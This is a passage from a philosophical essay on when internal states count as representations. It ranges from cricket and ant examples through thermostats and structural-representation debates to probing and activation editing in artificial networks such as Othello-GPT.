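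It is a good example because a pattern has to meet two conditions to count as a vehicle. It must correlate with something in the world, and the rest of the cricket must respond to it. A pattern that matched the sound but had no effect on steering wouldn't qualify, nor would one that caused steering but bore no relation to the sound. But a biologist who thought only about functions could have asked which part of AN2's activity helps the cricket escape, and would have run much the same experiment. Although the representational question came first, that doesn't show it was necessary for the research.

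Asking whether AN2's firing is about bats, ultrasound, or predators in general does more to test the attribution. Artiga leaves this question open and expects the answer to be informative. If other ultrasonic predators also helped shape the response, for instance, we would expect crickets to keep it in places that have those predators but no bats. Here too, however, the prediction comes from a claim about the history of selection, which we could make without saying what AN2 represents.

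Content may be more useful for comparing species. Ants of different species recognise dead nestmates by different chemicals and dispose of them in different ways. Leaf-cutter ants take the bodies to refuse chambers, fire ants scatter them around the nest, and *Strumigenys lopotyle* arranges fragments in a ring around its nest entrance. Classifying the mechanisms by the chemicals that trigger them, or by the movements that follow, would separate them, but Artiga groups them together because they all represent dead nestmates.

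One could object that within any one species, only the chemical matters. When experimenters put extracts from dead ants on live pupae, workers carried 90 per cent of the pupae to the refuse pile. We could have predicted that from the chemical, whereas "the ants remove what is dead" would have misled us. The philosopher Kim Sterelny contrasts ants with the piping plover, a shorebird that lures predators away from its nest with a distracting display. The plover takes account of an intruder's distance, its line of approach and how threatening it is. No single stimulus covers all these cases, so we have to mention danger to predict the plover's behaviour.

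Artiga replies that we need to mention corpses too, because ants could have evolved to recognise them by other signs, as some species did. Both views are right, but about different questions. "Danger" helps us predict what a particular plover will do. "Corpse" helps us understand why ants in general have mechanisms of this kind, but the chemical is a better guide to what a particular ant will carry out of the nest.

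### Content as a gloss

Egan accepts that content attributions are useful but doesn't treat them as part of the theory proper. On her view, a theory of a cognitive mechanism describes what the mechanism computes, how it does so, and the normal surroundings in which the computation helps the organism. Content is a *gloss* that connects this theory to the question we began with, such as how the cricket avoids bats. Different questions may call for different glosses. We might say that AN2 represents ultrasound when we are studying the cricket's hearing and bats when we are studying its survival, even though we have found no change in the neuron.

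This fits the cricket well. It explains why people who agree about every stage of the pathway can still disagree about its content, and why the disagreement rarely affects their experiments. The drawback is that if our interests help to determine what AN2 represents, they also help to determine whether a burst is false. But the cricket has wasted its effort, or been eaten, regardless of our interests. Egan can include that fact in the theory proper as a fact about surroundings and survival, but then the gloss leaves out the part of error that matters to the cricket.

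Ward (2026) provides material for another reply, which looks at what the attribution explains about the system itself. Ward argues that directive representations, which shape what a system does, help to explain how it reaches a particular outcome under varying conditions. Such a state must make a specific causal contribution to the outcome and be separable from any particular behaviour. For example, a thermostat dial set to 18 degrees turns the heating on in a cold room and leaves it off in a warm one, and both responses help to produce the same outcome. AN2 is a poor candidate, at least on the simple account of the pathway, because its bursts lead to only one sort of behaviour.

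Whether a state makes this kind of contribution doesn't depend on who is asking. Egan could accept that and still call the content a gloss on the contribution. But a gloss that picks out a real pattern in how systems reach their goals is more than a convenience, because anyone who refused to use it would have to describe the pattern another way.

### Crossing out the word

A practical test is to describe the system as well as possible by its causes, correlations and functions, without using "represents" or related words such as "accurate" and "false", and then ask which generalisation or prediction has been lost. The new description must not reintroduce content. If it has to specify, for each state, what the world would need to be like for the behaviour to work, it has restored the conditions of accuracy under another name.

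The test measures how much calling a state a representation adds to the explanation. It can't prove that the state doesn't represent. If teleosemantics is true, a functional description of AN2 still describes a representation, even though it doesn't use the word.

A simple robot, which Artiga takes from Shea, shows what a good result looks like. The robot drives along a line, slows down as it approaches a target and stops there. One internal component registers how far it has come. Another subtracts this from a fixed level to give the distance remaining, which controls the speed of the wheels. Suppose the target is 10 metres away and the first component reads a metre too high. The calculated distance remaining will reach zero when the robot is at 9 metres, so it will stop a metre short. If we mention only levels of activity, we can describe the subtraction but not say why it is useful or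 how far short the robot will stop. To predict the error, we have to say which distance each level should go with, which is the level's content.

If we know that a thermostat's metal strip bends as the room cools and closes the contact, we can predict when the furnace will start. If we add that engineers fitted the strip because its bend varies with the temperature, we can also explain why the device is useful and why glue ruins it. So far we have lost nothing by leaving out the word "represents", but we lose a little when we want to generalise about errors. If a thermostat represents the room as 3 degrees colder than it is, it will hold the room at about 21 degrees with the dial at 18, and at about 23 with the dial at 20. This holds whether the device contains a metal strip, a gas-filled bellows or an electronic sensor. We could say instead that the sensor is in the state it would normally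 be in if the room were 3 degrees colder, but that is just a longer way of saying when the representation would be accurate.

Attributing content to the wire explains less. If current flows when the room is already warm enough, we can say that the wire falsely represents the room as too cold, but this only lets us predict that the furnace will burn, which we knew from the current alone. The wire's error has no size, and nothing further along combines the current with a setting. So there is some reason to attribute content to the strip and not to the wire, though they differ only in how much the attribution tells us. How much they differ also depends on the dial. In a thermostat with a fixed setting and an on/off furnace, the size of the strip's error still tells us how far the room will be from that setting, but there is no other setting to make a prediction about.

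For the cricket, the result depends on what we put in the word's place. If we describe only the chain from ultrasound to steering, we can predict the turn, but we can't compare the cricket with insects that avoid bats in other ways, or say what went wrong when it flees from a loudspeaker. Adding that the pathway's function is to protect the cricket from bats lets us say what went wrong, but makes the description too broad. Suppose a moth has scales that muffle the echoes of a bat's calls. The scales also protect it from bats, but a loudspeaker can't trigger a false alarm in them, because they do the same thing whether or not a bat is near. To separate the two defences, we have to add that AN2 helps only if its bursts tend to occur when bats are near.

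"AN2 represents bats" is a brief way to put this, and it lets us correctly predict that the cricket's defence, unlike the moth's scales, can suffer from misses and false alarms. The size of an error is irrelevant, at least if we treat each burst as a simple warning. But "AN2 is a bat detector" is just as brief and supports the same predictions.

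## Choosing between a threshold, a scale and equal status for detectors

Calling AN2 a bat detector leaves open whether it is a representation. There are four main answers. The first is that representations must reach a threshold that detectors miss. The second is that detectors are representations, but only to a low degree. The third is that only features such as structure and decoupling come in degrees, so a detector's low score on them doesn't settle whether it is a representation. The fourth is that detectors are representations in the same full sense as maps. The series of increasingly coarse springs seems to count against the first answer, because it leads from a measuring instrument to a switch without any obvious threshold.

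### The springs as a chain of small steps

If we suppose that someone relies on each spring to weigh things, the argument runs as follows:

1. A spring that moves at every gram is a structural representation of weight.
2. If a spring that moves every *n* grams is a structural representation of weight, so is one that moves every 2*n* grams.
3. So a spring that first moves at about 131 kilograms is a structural representation of weight.

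If we apply the second premise seventeen times, we go from 1 gram to 131,072 grams, and for ordinary loads the last spring is just a switch.

Arguments of this form can lead to plainly false conclusions. For example, it is day at noon, and if it is day at one moment, it is still day a second later. After 43,200 of these steps, we have to conclude that it is day at midnight. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. They still disagree about which part of it to reject, but almost nobody accepts the conclusion. A vague boundary separates noon from midnight, and it leaves us unsure only about times like ten minutes after sunset.

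Some chains of small steps are sound, though. If we replace a regular polygon that has 100 sides with one that has 99, then 98, and so on, we reach a triangle after 97 steps. The triangle is still a polygon, because every step gave us a closed figure with straight sides, and a polygon only has to be that. But the same steps took us from a figure that looks round to one that doesn't, although nobody could say which step made the difference.

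Defenders of the argument can answer that being a structural representation is like being a polygon rather than like looking round. On their definition, a vehicle needs a homomorphism and a consumer that exploits it, and two states are enough for both. That is a fair answer, but it means the argument rests entirely on the definition, and the springs only illustrate it. Anyone who thinks a structural representation needs *rich* structure will treat it as more like looking round.

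### Running the steps backwards

If we are more confident about the switch than about the finest spring, we could start from the claim that the switch isn't a structural representation. If a spring that moves every 2*n* grams isn't one, neither is a spring that moves every *n* grams. After seventeen such steps, we conclude that the finest spring isn't one either. This argument uses no new premise, because "if not 2*n*, then not *n*" is logically equivalent to "if *n*, then 2*n*".

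At most, then, the series could establish that its two ends have the same status. Liberals use the continuity to argue that detectors are representations because maps are, but a sceptic could equally use it to argue that maps are not representations because detectors are not. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, the philosopher Marco Facchin places his earlier paper, *Structural Representations Do Not Meet the Job Description Challenge* (2021), with Morgan's among those that treat structural representations and detectors as the same thing. Ramsey had held that detectors fail his challenge and map-like representations pass it. If there is no difference between them, he must be wrong about one of them, and a sceptic can say that both fail.

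The same reversal is possible with theories of content. Teleosemantics implies that many detectors are representations. Most philosophers consider this a fault, and some reject the theory while others amend it to avoid the implication. Artiga instead counts the implication as evidence that detectors represent. Both sides reason validly from what they find more certain, so pointing out the implication again won't settle the dispute.

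Facchin now thinks that "structural representation" covers at least four different things. A *structural map* is a single vehicle whose parts mirror the parts of its target. In a *structural simulation*, a system's changes of state mirror changes in the world. For example, a shop's computer might subtract an input that stands for a sale from a state that stands for the stock, to get a state that stands for what is left. We have seen that the springs don't lead to maps. They don't lead to simulations either, because nothing computes a spring's next length from its present one.

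### Five definitions of structural representation

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, suspects that the two sides have been arguing at cross-purposes because they mean different things by "exploiting" a structure. He sets out five definitions, each stricter than the one before, and finds a mechanism that satisfies each:

| What the system has to do | Mechanism that does it |
|---|---|
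| Rely on each state's matching something in the world | An on/off cell that responds to ultrasound |
| Rely on a relation between states as well | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
| Have a component that responds to the relation itself | Neurons that respond when other cells fire in step |
| Perform various mathematical operations on the states | A bee's comparison of a remembered view with the present one |
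| Work offline | A rat's cognitive map |

The cricket's cell meets only the first definition. Suppose it fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and a drug raises this ratio to 100. If the cell is still on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't, the cricket escapes as often as before. The drug has changed the relation between the two states, but the cricket's escape doesn't depend on that relation.

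A bee can rely on such a relation without having a map, and two linked detectors may be all it needs. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Bees there learn to link pink with nectar, while bees beside a sunflower field learn to link yellow with nectar. When the paint disappears, only the second group still has a reliable way to find food. The link inside the bee is useful to the extent that it matches a lasting connection between colour and nectar.

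The third definition fits a hypothesis about how the brain keeps track of which features belong together. When we see a yellow circle and a green square, separate groups of cells respond to the colours and the shapes. If the cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in synchrony, this could mark yellow and round as features of one object, and other neurons could respond to the timing. The fourth fits an animal that stores a view from near some food, then later compares it with what it sees and moves to reduce the difference. The fifth adds something that some place cells do. Before a rat sets out, they fire in the order in which it will pass through their locations.

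Artiga uses this series to argue against the view that the clearest representations owe their status to exploiting a structural correspondence. In a broad sense, every mechanism in the table exploits one, including the cricket's cell, which few people would offer as a clear case. Unlike the cell, the rat's map can be used offline and has a richer set of operations, and we already had reasons to connect these features with representation. So Artiga suggests that they, rather than the correspondence, explain why the rat's map is such a clear case.

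This shows that correspondence isn't enough, but it may still contribute. Every room in a house contains oxygen, so if only the kitchen is on fire, a dropped match may explain why, but the fire still needs oxygen. Similarly, a rat that rehearsed its route offline with the places in a random order would gain little from it. Artiga grants that offline reasoning probably requires some structural correspondence, so the map could be a clear case because it combines correspondence with offline use.

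His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that offline use, rich operations and sensitivity to relations don't reliably occur together. For example, a circadian clock can keep time for some days without light, although Artiga counts it as a detector. If a system can have one of these extra features without the others, a definition that requires all of them may pick out an arbitrary combination.

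### Thresholds

Burge thinks *perceptual constancy* is a better threshold, at least for perception. This is the ability to pick out the same property despite changes in how it stimulates the senses.

Suppose that white paper reflects 80 per cent of the light that falls on it and coal reflects 4 per cent. If sunlight supplies 2,000 units of light and shade supplies 100, these amounts reach the eye:

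| | In shade | In sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 80 | 1,600 |
| Coal | 4 | 80 |

Paper in the shade can send the eye as much light as coal in the sun. A light meter would give the same reading for both, but we can usually tell them apart because our visual system takes account of the lighting. In the simplest case, it could divide the light from each surface by an estimate of the illumination. This gives 80/100 = 0.8 for the paper and 80/2,000 = 0.04 for the coal. The result tracks the share of light the surface reflects rather than the amount that reaches the eye.

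Schulte combines some of Burge's insights with a version of teleosemantics that emphasises how a system *produces* a state, not just how it uses one. If perceptual representation requires constancy, AN2 would not qualify on the simple account of its pathway, because it responds to ultrasound at the ear without distinguishing a loud, distant source from a quiet, nearby one. The thermostat's strip would not qualify either, because it bends the same way whether the room is warm or the sun is shining on the housing.

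Constancy is an attractive threshold because it marks a real difference in what a system can do and gives us a reason to mention the paper or the coal, not just the light. But a surprisingly simple system can meet it. We could put a light sensor next to the thermostat's temperature sensor and subtract the estimated effect of the sun, so that a reading of 20 degrees with 9 due to sunlight becomes 11. This is a simple kind of constancy, but the second sensor is unlikely to persuade anyone who finds it absurd that a thermostat represents the temperature.

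Constancy can't be the threshold for representation in general, either. The village sketch has no senses and therefore no perceptual constancy, yet it is clearly a representation.

Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, use exploited structure instead. On their account, a state is a cognitive representation if it meets four conditions:

- It corresponds structurally to something relevant to the system's task.
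- The correspondence guides the system's action.
- The system can use the state offline.
- The system can detect when the state is wrong.

Their main example is a rat's cognitive map. They compare their method to calling something a duck if it looks and quacks like one, and note that we call hearts "pumps" for similar reasons.

These conditions identify clear cases well, but Lee and Calder present them as sufficient for representation, not necessary, and explicitly allow that there may be other ways to represent. We therefore can't use the conditions to exclude the strip or AN2. To turn the account into a threshold, we would have to make all four conditions necessary and then answer Artiga's objection that such features don't always occur together.

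### In what way zero is a number

Millikan's remark that detectors are representations "in the way zero is a number" is compatible with giving them full status, provided we don't treat them as typical. Zero is as much a number as seven, since 7 − 7 needs an answer just as 7 − 6 does. But it is a limiting case that requires exceptions, such as the ban on dividing by zero, and nobody would start with zero to explain what numbers are for.

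The comparison fits the springs less well because a two-state spring still carries some information. If anything in the series corresponds to zero, it is the spring that never moves, and that spring isn't a detector.

Equal status has the advantage of needing neither a threshold nor a ranking. Its main problem is that it seems to make the thermostat's wire a representation. The wire fits the definition of a detector well, since Artiga allows that other detectors can supply the input and that the effect may just be more activity further along. The wire isn't innate, but he regards innateness as less central. He claims only that *many* detectors are representations, so he could make an exception of the wire, but he would need a reason that didn't also exclude AN2.

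### A fine thermometer and a two-state timer

We could avoid both thresholds and equal status by saying that the strip represents a little and a map represents a lot. Clark and Toribio's continuum is a view of this kind. Such a view works only if we can compare different systems, which is difficult if representation has more than one dimension.

A thermometer that distinguishes 64 equally likely temperatures carries 6 bits, but its reading depends entirely on the present temperature. A timer in a windowless hen house has two states, "day" and "night", that turn a lamp on and off. It carries at most 1 bit about the time of day, but stays roughly right for ten days after its outdoor light sensor fails. The timer therefore has less structure than the thermometer but more decoupling.

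The lamp responds only to "day" or "night", so the vehicle it uses has two states, even though the timer's mechanism must be more complex to count the hours. This suggests that useful decoupling often depends on some hidden structure.

Let us say that one system exceeds another if it does at least as well on every scale and better on at least one. An almanac that lists the time of sunrise for each day of the year exceeds the timer, because it makes far more distinctions and will still be right after ten days in the dark. But neither the thermometer nor the timer exceeds the other. We could force a ranking by adding the two scales together, for example with

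score = bits + *c* × days without input.

The thermometer scores 6 and the timer scores 1 + 10*c*, so the timer scores higher only if *c* is greater than 0.5. Nothing about either device determines what *c* should be. A task might determine it, since the farmer who wants the hens to keep laying needs the timer and a cook making jam needs the thermometer. But then we are ranking the devices by their usefulness for a task, not by how much they represent.

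This doesn't refute graded status. One person can be healthier than another even though we can't always rank someone with a weak heart against someone with failing eyesight. Similarly, the almanac could be more of a representation than the timer even if the thermometer and the timer couldn't be ranked against each other. But we do have to give up the idea of a single number, such as 0.2 for AN2.

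### Could representation be like mass?

Defenders of graded status can answer the worry about pan-representationalism by granting that everything may represent to some degree. Differences in degree could still be explanatory, just as mass isn't trivial even though every object we can pick up has it.

The reply is right that a property can be universal and still explain things, but mass does so because objects have different amounts of it and a law connects those amounts with what happens. If we push a 10-kilogram trolley and a 20-kilogram trolley with 20 newtons each, the law *a* = *F*/*m* gives accelerations of 2 and 1 metres per second squared. We can also add masses, because the two trolleys tied together behave like one of 30 kilograms. Michell (2020) describes the traditional theory of measurement in terms of quantities, magnitudes and ratios. Mass is a quantity, 20 kilograms is a magnitude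 of it, and the second trolley has twice the mass of the first. It is hard to see what it would mean for a map to be twice as much of a representation as a thermostat.

If any mapping were allowed, a rock would represent everything with the right number of parts. The comparison would then fail, because this would be like every object having every mass. So the reply needs at least some of the filters that excluded rocks and walls.

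With the relation fixed in advance, the bit is a natural candidate for the unit, and in one special case there is even a law. Suppose a gambler bets at even odds on a fair coin and gets tips that are right three times in four. Each tip carries about 0.19 bits about the toss. To make the money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the gambler should stake half of it each time. It then grows by half after a win and shrinks by half after a loss, so the average change in its logarithm is

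0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

The two figures match because, in bets of this kind, the information in the tip equals the growth it makes possible. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proved this in 1956.

This is about as close to *a* = *F*/*m* as we could hope for, but it is a law about information. A steel rail's length also carries bits about the temperature, but nothing relies on them as the gambler relies on the tips. Once we require a consumer, the quantity is no longer universal. Bits may also be the wrong measure outside this special case. When the task was to decide which of two bags was heavier, for example, the better spring was the one that put more pairs of weights in the right order. The comparison with mass therefore gives us a good reason not to worry if everything carries information, but it doesn't make it any more plausible that everything represents.

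### Measures from neuroscience

Neuroscientists already use several graded measures, usually without combining them. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) distinguish four in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. In their example, someone looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it. We want to know whether a neural response *r* represents the apple's ripeness *s*. Other features, such as its colour, are *n*. *H* measures how much something varies, in bits, and *I* measures how much information one thing carries about another.

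- *Sensitivity* is *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*s*), the share of the variation in ripeness that the response captures.
- *Specificity* is *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*r*), the share of the variation in the response that ripeness explains.
- *Invariance* is 1 − *I*(*n*;*r*|*s*)/*H*(*r*|*s*). It is 1 if colour tells us nothing more about the response once we know how ripe the apple is.
- *Functionality* is whether later processes use the response as information about ripeness.

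The first three run from 0 to 1. Functionality is causal, so correlations alone can't establish it. The best evidence comes from interventions. For example, Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and this biased the animals' reports towards that direction.

These measures show that constancy comes in degrees. Suppose the four combinations of paper, coal, sun and shade are equally likely. Half the time, a light meter reads 80, and we can't tell from that reading which surface it is facing. Its sensitivity to the surface is 0.5, its specificity is 0.33 and its invariance to the lighting is 0. A second device corrects for the lighting and reports "paper" or "coal", but misidentifies one in ten pieces of paper in the shade and one in ten pieces of coal in the sun. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.71, and its invariance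 is 0.82. Anyone who makes constancy the threshold has to decide whether 0.82 is enough or accept that the threshold is vague, though a vague threshold can still exclude the light meter.

A detector needn't get a low score on these measures. If the dial is set to 18 degrees and the room is equally likely to be at each whole degree from 11 to 20, the thermostat's contact has a sensitivity of only 0.27 to the exact temperature, but a sensitivity of 1 to whether the room is colder than 18 degrees. Its specificity is 1 in both cases. A state's score therefore depends on what we say it is supposed to represent, and a low score may only mean that we have chosen the wrong content.

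In the brain, the measures can conflict. Information can't increase along a causal chain, so later stages of visual processing can't be more sensitive to the kind of object present than the earlier stages that feed them. But later responses tend to be more specific to the kind of object and more invariant to details such as its orientation. The thermometer and the timer were chosen to produce a conflict like this, but it also arises in ordinary vision. Pohl and colleagues deliberately don't rank the combinations of scores as stronger or weaker evidence.

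Decoupling isn't among their dimensions, because they focus on representations that carry information about the actual state of the world. Decoupling can even lower a score. If a rat's place cells fire while it is planning a route, their activity becomes less specific to where the rat is now. We could restore the score by treating the rat's future location as the feature, but only if we already knew what the rat was planning.

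An earlier paper, *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022), states the same four criteria and describes them as graded in practice rather than all-or-none. This supports the claim that the features they describe come in degrees, but not the claim that representational status does.

### What each choice costs

The four answers differ less about the thermostat's mechanism than about what to call it:

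| | Thermostat's strip | AN2 | Walker's sketch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at constancy | No | Probably not | Doesn't apply | A second sensor may be enough to pass |
| Threshold at Lee and Calder's four conditions, if necessary | No | No | Yes, with the walker's help | The conditions may not belong together |
| Graded status | A little | A little | A lot | There may be no single ranking |
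| Graded features | Needs a separate test | Needs a separate test | Needs a separate test | Status remains open |
| Equal status | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard to exclude the wire |

Accepting graded features requires the fewest assumptions, because every other answer except equal status already depends on them. A threshold has to be set on some feature, and graded status has to combine several. The usual complaint is that graded features leave the most important question unanswered, since someone could accept that richer structure and better-timed decoupling help animals succeed and still deny that anything in the animals' heads is a representation.

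We can fill that gap with our existing test, which requires a consumer, a function and success that depends on the relation. The strip and AN2 pass, so Artiga is right on this point, but we needn't accept that their content explains as much as a map's, since that depends on the features. The wire also passes, which is uncomfortable. Saying that it represents commits us to very little, though, because it has only two states, no decoupling and no order for anything downstream to use.

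Those who can't accept that result can set a higher threshold, and constancy is probably the best one for perception. Such a threshold is likely to be vague, and it wouldn't replace the measurements. Even if we agreed that AN2 was above the threshold, we couldn't predict how the cricket will behave without finding out what AN2 responds to, how many distinctions the cricket's muscles use and what happens when the ultrasound stops.

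## Making a partial claim about an artificial neural network

These questions are slow to answer for a cricket because nobody can record from all of its neurons at once or set one to an exact value. Both are easy in an artificial neural network. The network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous ones. These numbers are the network's *activations*, and the activations in a given layer are a natural candidate for a vehicle.

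Activations aren't labeled, so researchers train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun. The probe receives only the activations, not the network's input. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe can also respond to combinations of activations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares probing to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

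A probe reads a network's activations from outside, as a forester counts a tree's rings. If the probe can extract some information, the activations carry it, but *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that carrying information about something doesn't amount to representing it.

A claim about representation therefore needs more support than a trained probe. We name the vehicle and the content, and compare the probe with a control. We then change the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes as we would expect if they had that content. We also find out which relations the later layers use and how much the state depends on the present input. We state the claim only after these steps, one dimension at a time.

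### A network trained on lists of moves

The best-known case uses the board game Othello. Black and White take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the state of the board, but working out a disc's colour from the list requires tracking these changes.

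In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on such lists. It is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with eight layers and 512 activations per layer for each move. Its vocabulary is the 60 tiles where players can move, since discs occupy the other four from the start. The researchers gave it no board and no rules, and trained it only to predict the next move.

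One version of the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on a much smaller set of championship games. On new games, the first version's top predicted move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, while an untrained network's was illegal 93.29 per cent of the time. To test whether the network had just memorised games, the researchers trained another version without any game that opened on tile C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

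Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system's training goal doesn't settle how the system achieves it. They are replying to critics who say that a system trained only to predict sequences can't really know anything. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and as a by-product we track the truth, at least sometimes. Similarly, a network could predict legal moves by tracking the board. Training could then give a state of the network the function of tracking the board, much as natural selection gave AN2 the function of helping crickets escape from bats.

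The vehicle we are considering is the set of 512 activations in one layer after the latest move. Its supposed content is whether each tile is empty, black or white.

### Comparing the probe with a control

Suppose a probe reads a property correctly 95 per cent of the time, and we train an identical probe to read arbitrary labels from the same activations. If the second probe scores 90 per cent, it learns arbitrary labels almost as well as the first learns the property, so the first probe's score is weak evidence that the network represents the property. If the second scores 60 per cent, the property is much easier to read than arbitrary labels, and the first probe's score is stronger evidence.

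We can't simply pick a new random label for every example. No probe could then beat chance on examples it hadn't seen, so even a probe with a huge capacity for memorising would look good by comparison. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, solved this problem by making the labels arbitrary but consistent. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task, they gave each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be an adverb, for example. A probe can only learn this by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's *selectivity*:

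| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, so accuracy alone wouldn't distinguish them. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe even did slightly better with arbitrary labels (93.0 per cent) than with real ones (92.3 per cent).

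Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate at predicting parts of speech from ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than from its second (96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe infer the part of speech from the word instead of reading it from the activations.

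Control tasks have their own weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduces a probing method that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success with random labels must come entirely from the probe. This criticism is fair, because the labels depend on which word it is, and the activations carry that information.

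The method is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy. Researchers have also adapted the arbitrary labels to test for particular shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so their predictions relied on something besides position.

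Li and colleagues used a different control for Othello-GPT. They trained the same probes on a network with random weights, which carries some information about the moves but has learned nothing about the game. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached in any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
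| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear result is strong, because the same kind of probe does about fifteen times worse on the untrained network. That comparison shows how much of the board a probe can recover without the network's training. It is therefore more relevant to a claim about what the network has learned than a random-label control, which would measure how much the probe can memorise.

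### Whose disc it is

The linear probes seem to do badly, but we need a baseline to judge them by. About 47 per cent of the tiles hold a disc. A probe that found every disc but guessed its colour would be wrong about half of the discs, or about 23.5 per cent of all tiles. The linear probes were therefore detecting the discs but learning almost nothing about their colours.

Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form. But this conclusion depended on how they had labeled the discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) used the same trained network and found that linear probes work well when they are trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

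A little algebra shows why the question matters. Let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign and white when they differ. Suppose that the activations carry *m* and *t* separately, and that a linear probe calculates

score = *am* + *bt* + *d*,

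and calls the disc black if the score is positive and white if it is negative. There are two ways for a disc to be black (*m* = *t* = 1 and *m* = *t* = −1). Adding their scores gives 2*d*, so *d* must be positive. There are also two ways for it to be white, and adding their scores gives 2*d* again, so *d* must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both, yet a linear probe for *m* alone would be trivial.

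So a poor result may only mean that we tested for the wrong content, as we would if we tested the thermostat's contact for the exact temperature. But anyone who tries enough descriptions of the content will eventually find one that a probe can decode, so each new description needs its own control and a fresh test.

### Editing the board

A probe could decode the board state perfectly from activations that nothing else in the network uses. *Use and usability* (2026) suggests that such information may not count as a representation, however easy it is to decode, because it would not affect the network's behaviour.

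To find out whether Othello-GPT uses the state of the board, Li and colleagues edited the network's activations while it was running. If tile E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc as black. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its top *N* predictions with the *N* legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

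They tried this on 1,000 positions from legal play. The network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, both judged by the edited board. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least about 94 per cent of the predictions were completely right.

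This is good evidence that the later layers use the state of the board. The edit changed neither the list of moves nor the weights of the network, yet the predictions changed as the new content required. The impossible boards are especially informative, because the network can't have memorised what to do in positions that never occur. However, the figures come from the starting layer that worked best.

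*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed for representation in language models. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Probes with controls address the first criterion, and edits to the activations address the second. Both criteria can be met in part, because a probe may read some tiles better than others and an edit may succeed in only some positions.

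The edited board also seems to meet the third criterion. In the actual game E6 is white, but the activations now have it as black, and the network makes just the mistakes we would expect as a result. *Representation in large language models* objects to making misrepresentation a criterion, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing *by themselves*. A correct map doesn't help a walker who can't read it. That is true, but here we also know how the later layers use the board. Knowing this and that the board is wrong about E6, we can predict which illegal moves the network will make, which we couldn't do if we knew only that the activations had changed.

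### A map that can turn anything into anything

Successful edits are less convincing if we can interpret the activations however we like. In *causal abstraction*, researchers compare a network with an algorithm that might explain what it does. They use an *alignment map* to translate the activations into new variables, and match some of these to the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm and its match in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree.

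*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". One possible algorithm has a variable for whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Here the giver is the second person, Kristi, so the algorithm answers with the first, "Juana". If we copy in the variable's value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the algorithm should switch its answer to "Kristi". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

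Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, *every* algorithm for a task matches *every* network that performs it, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Different inputs never lead to the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
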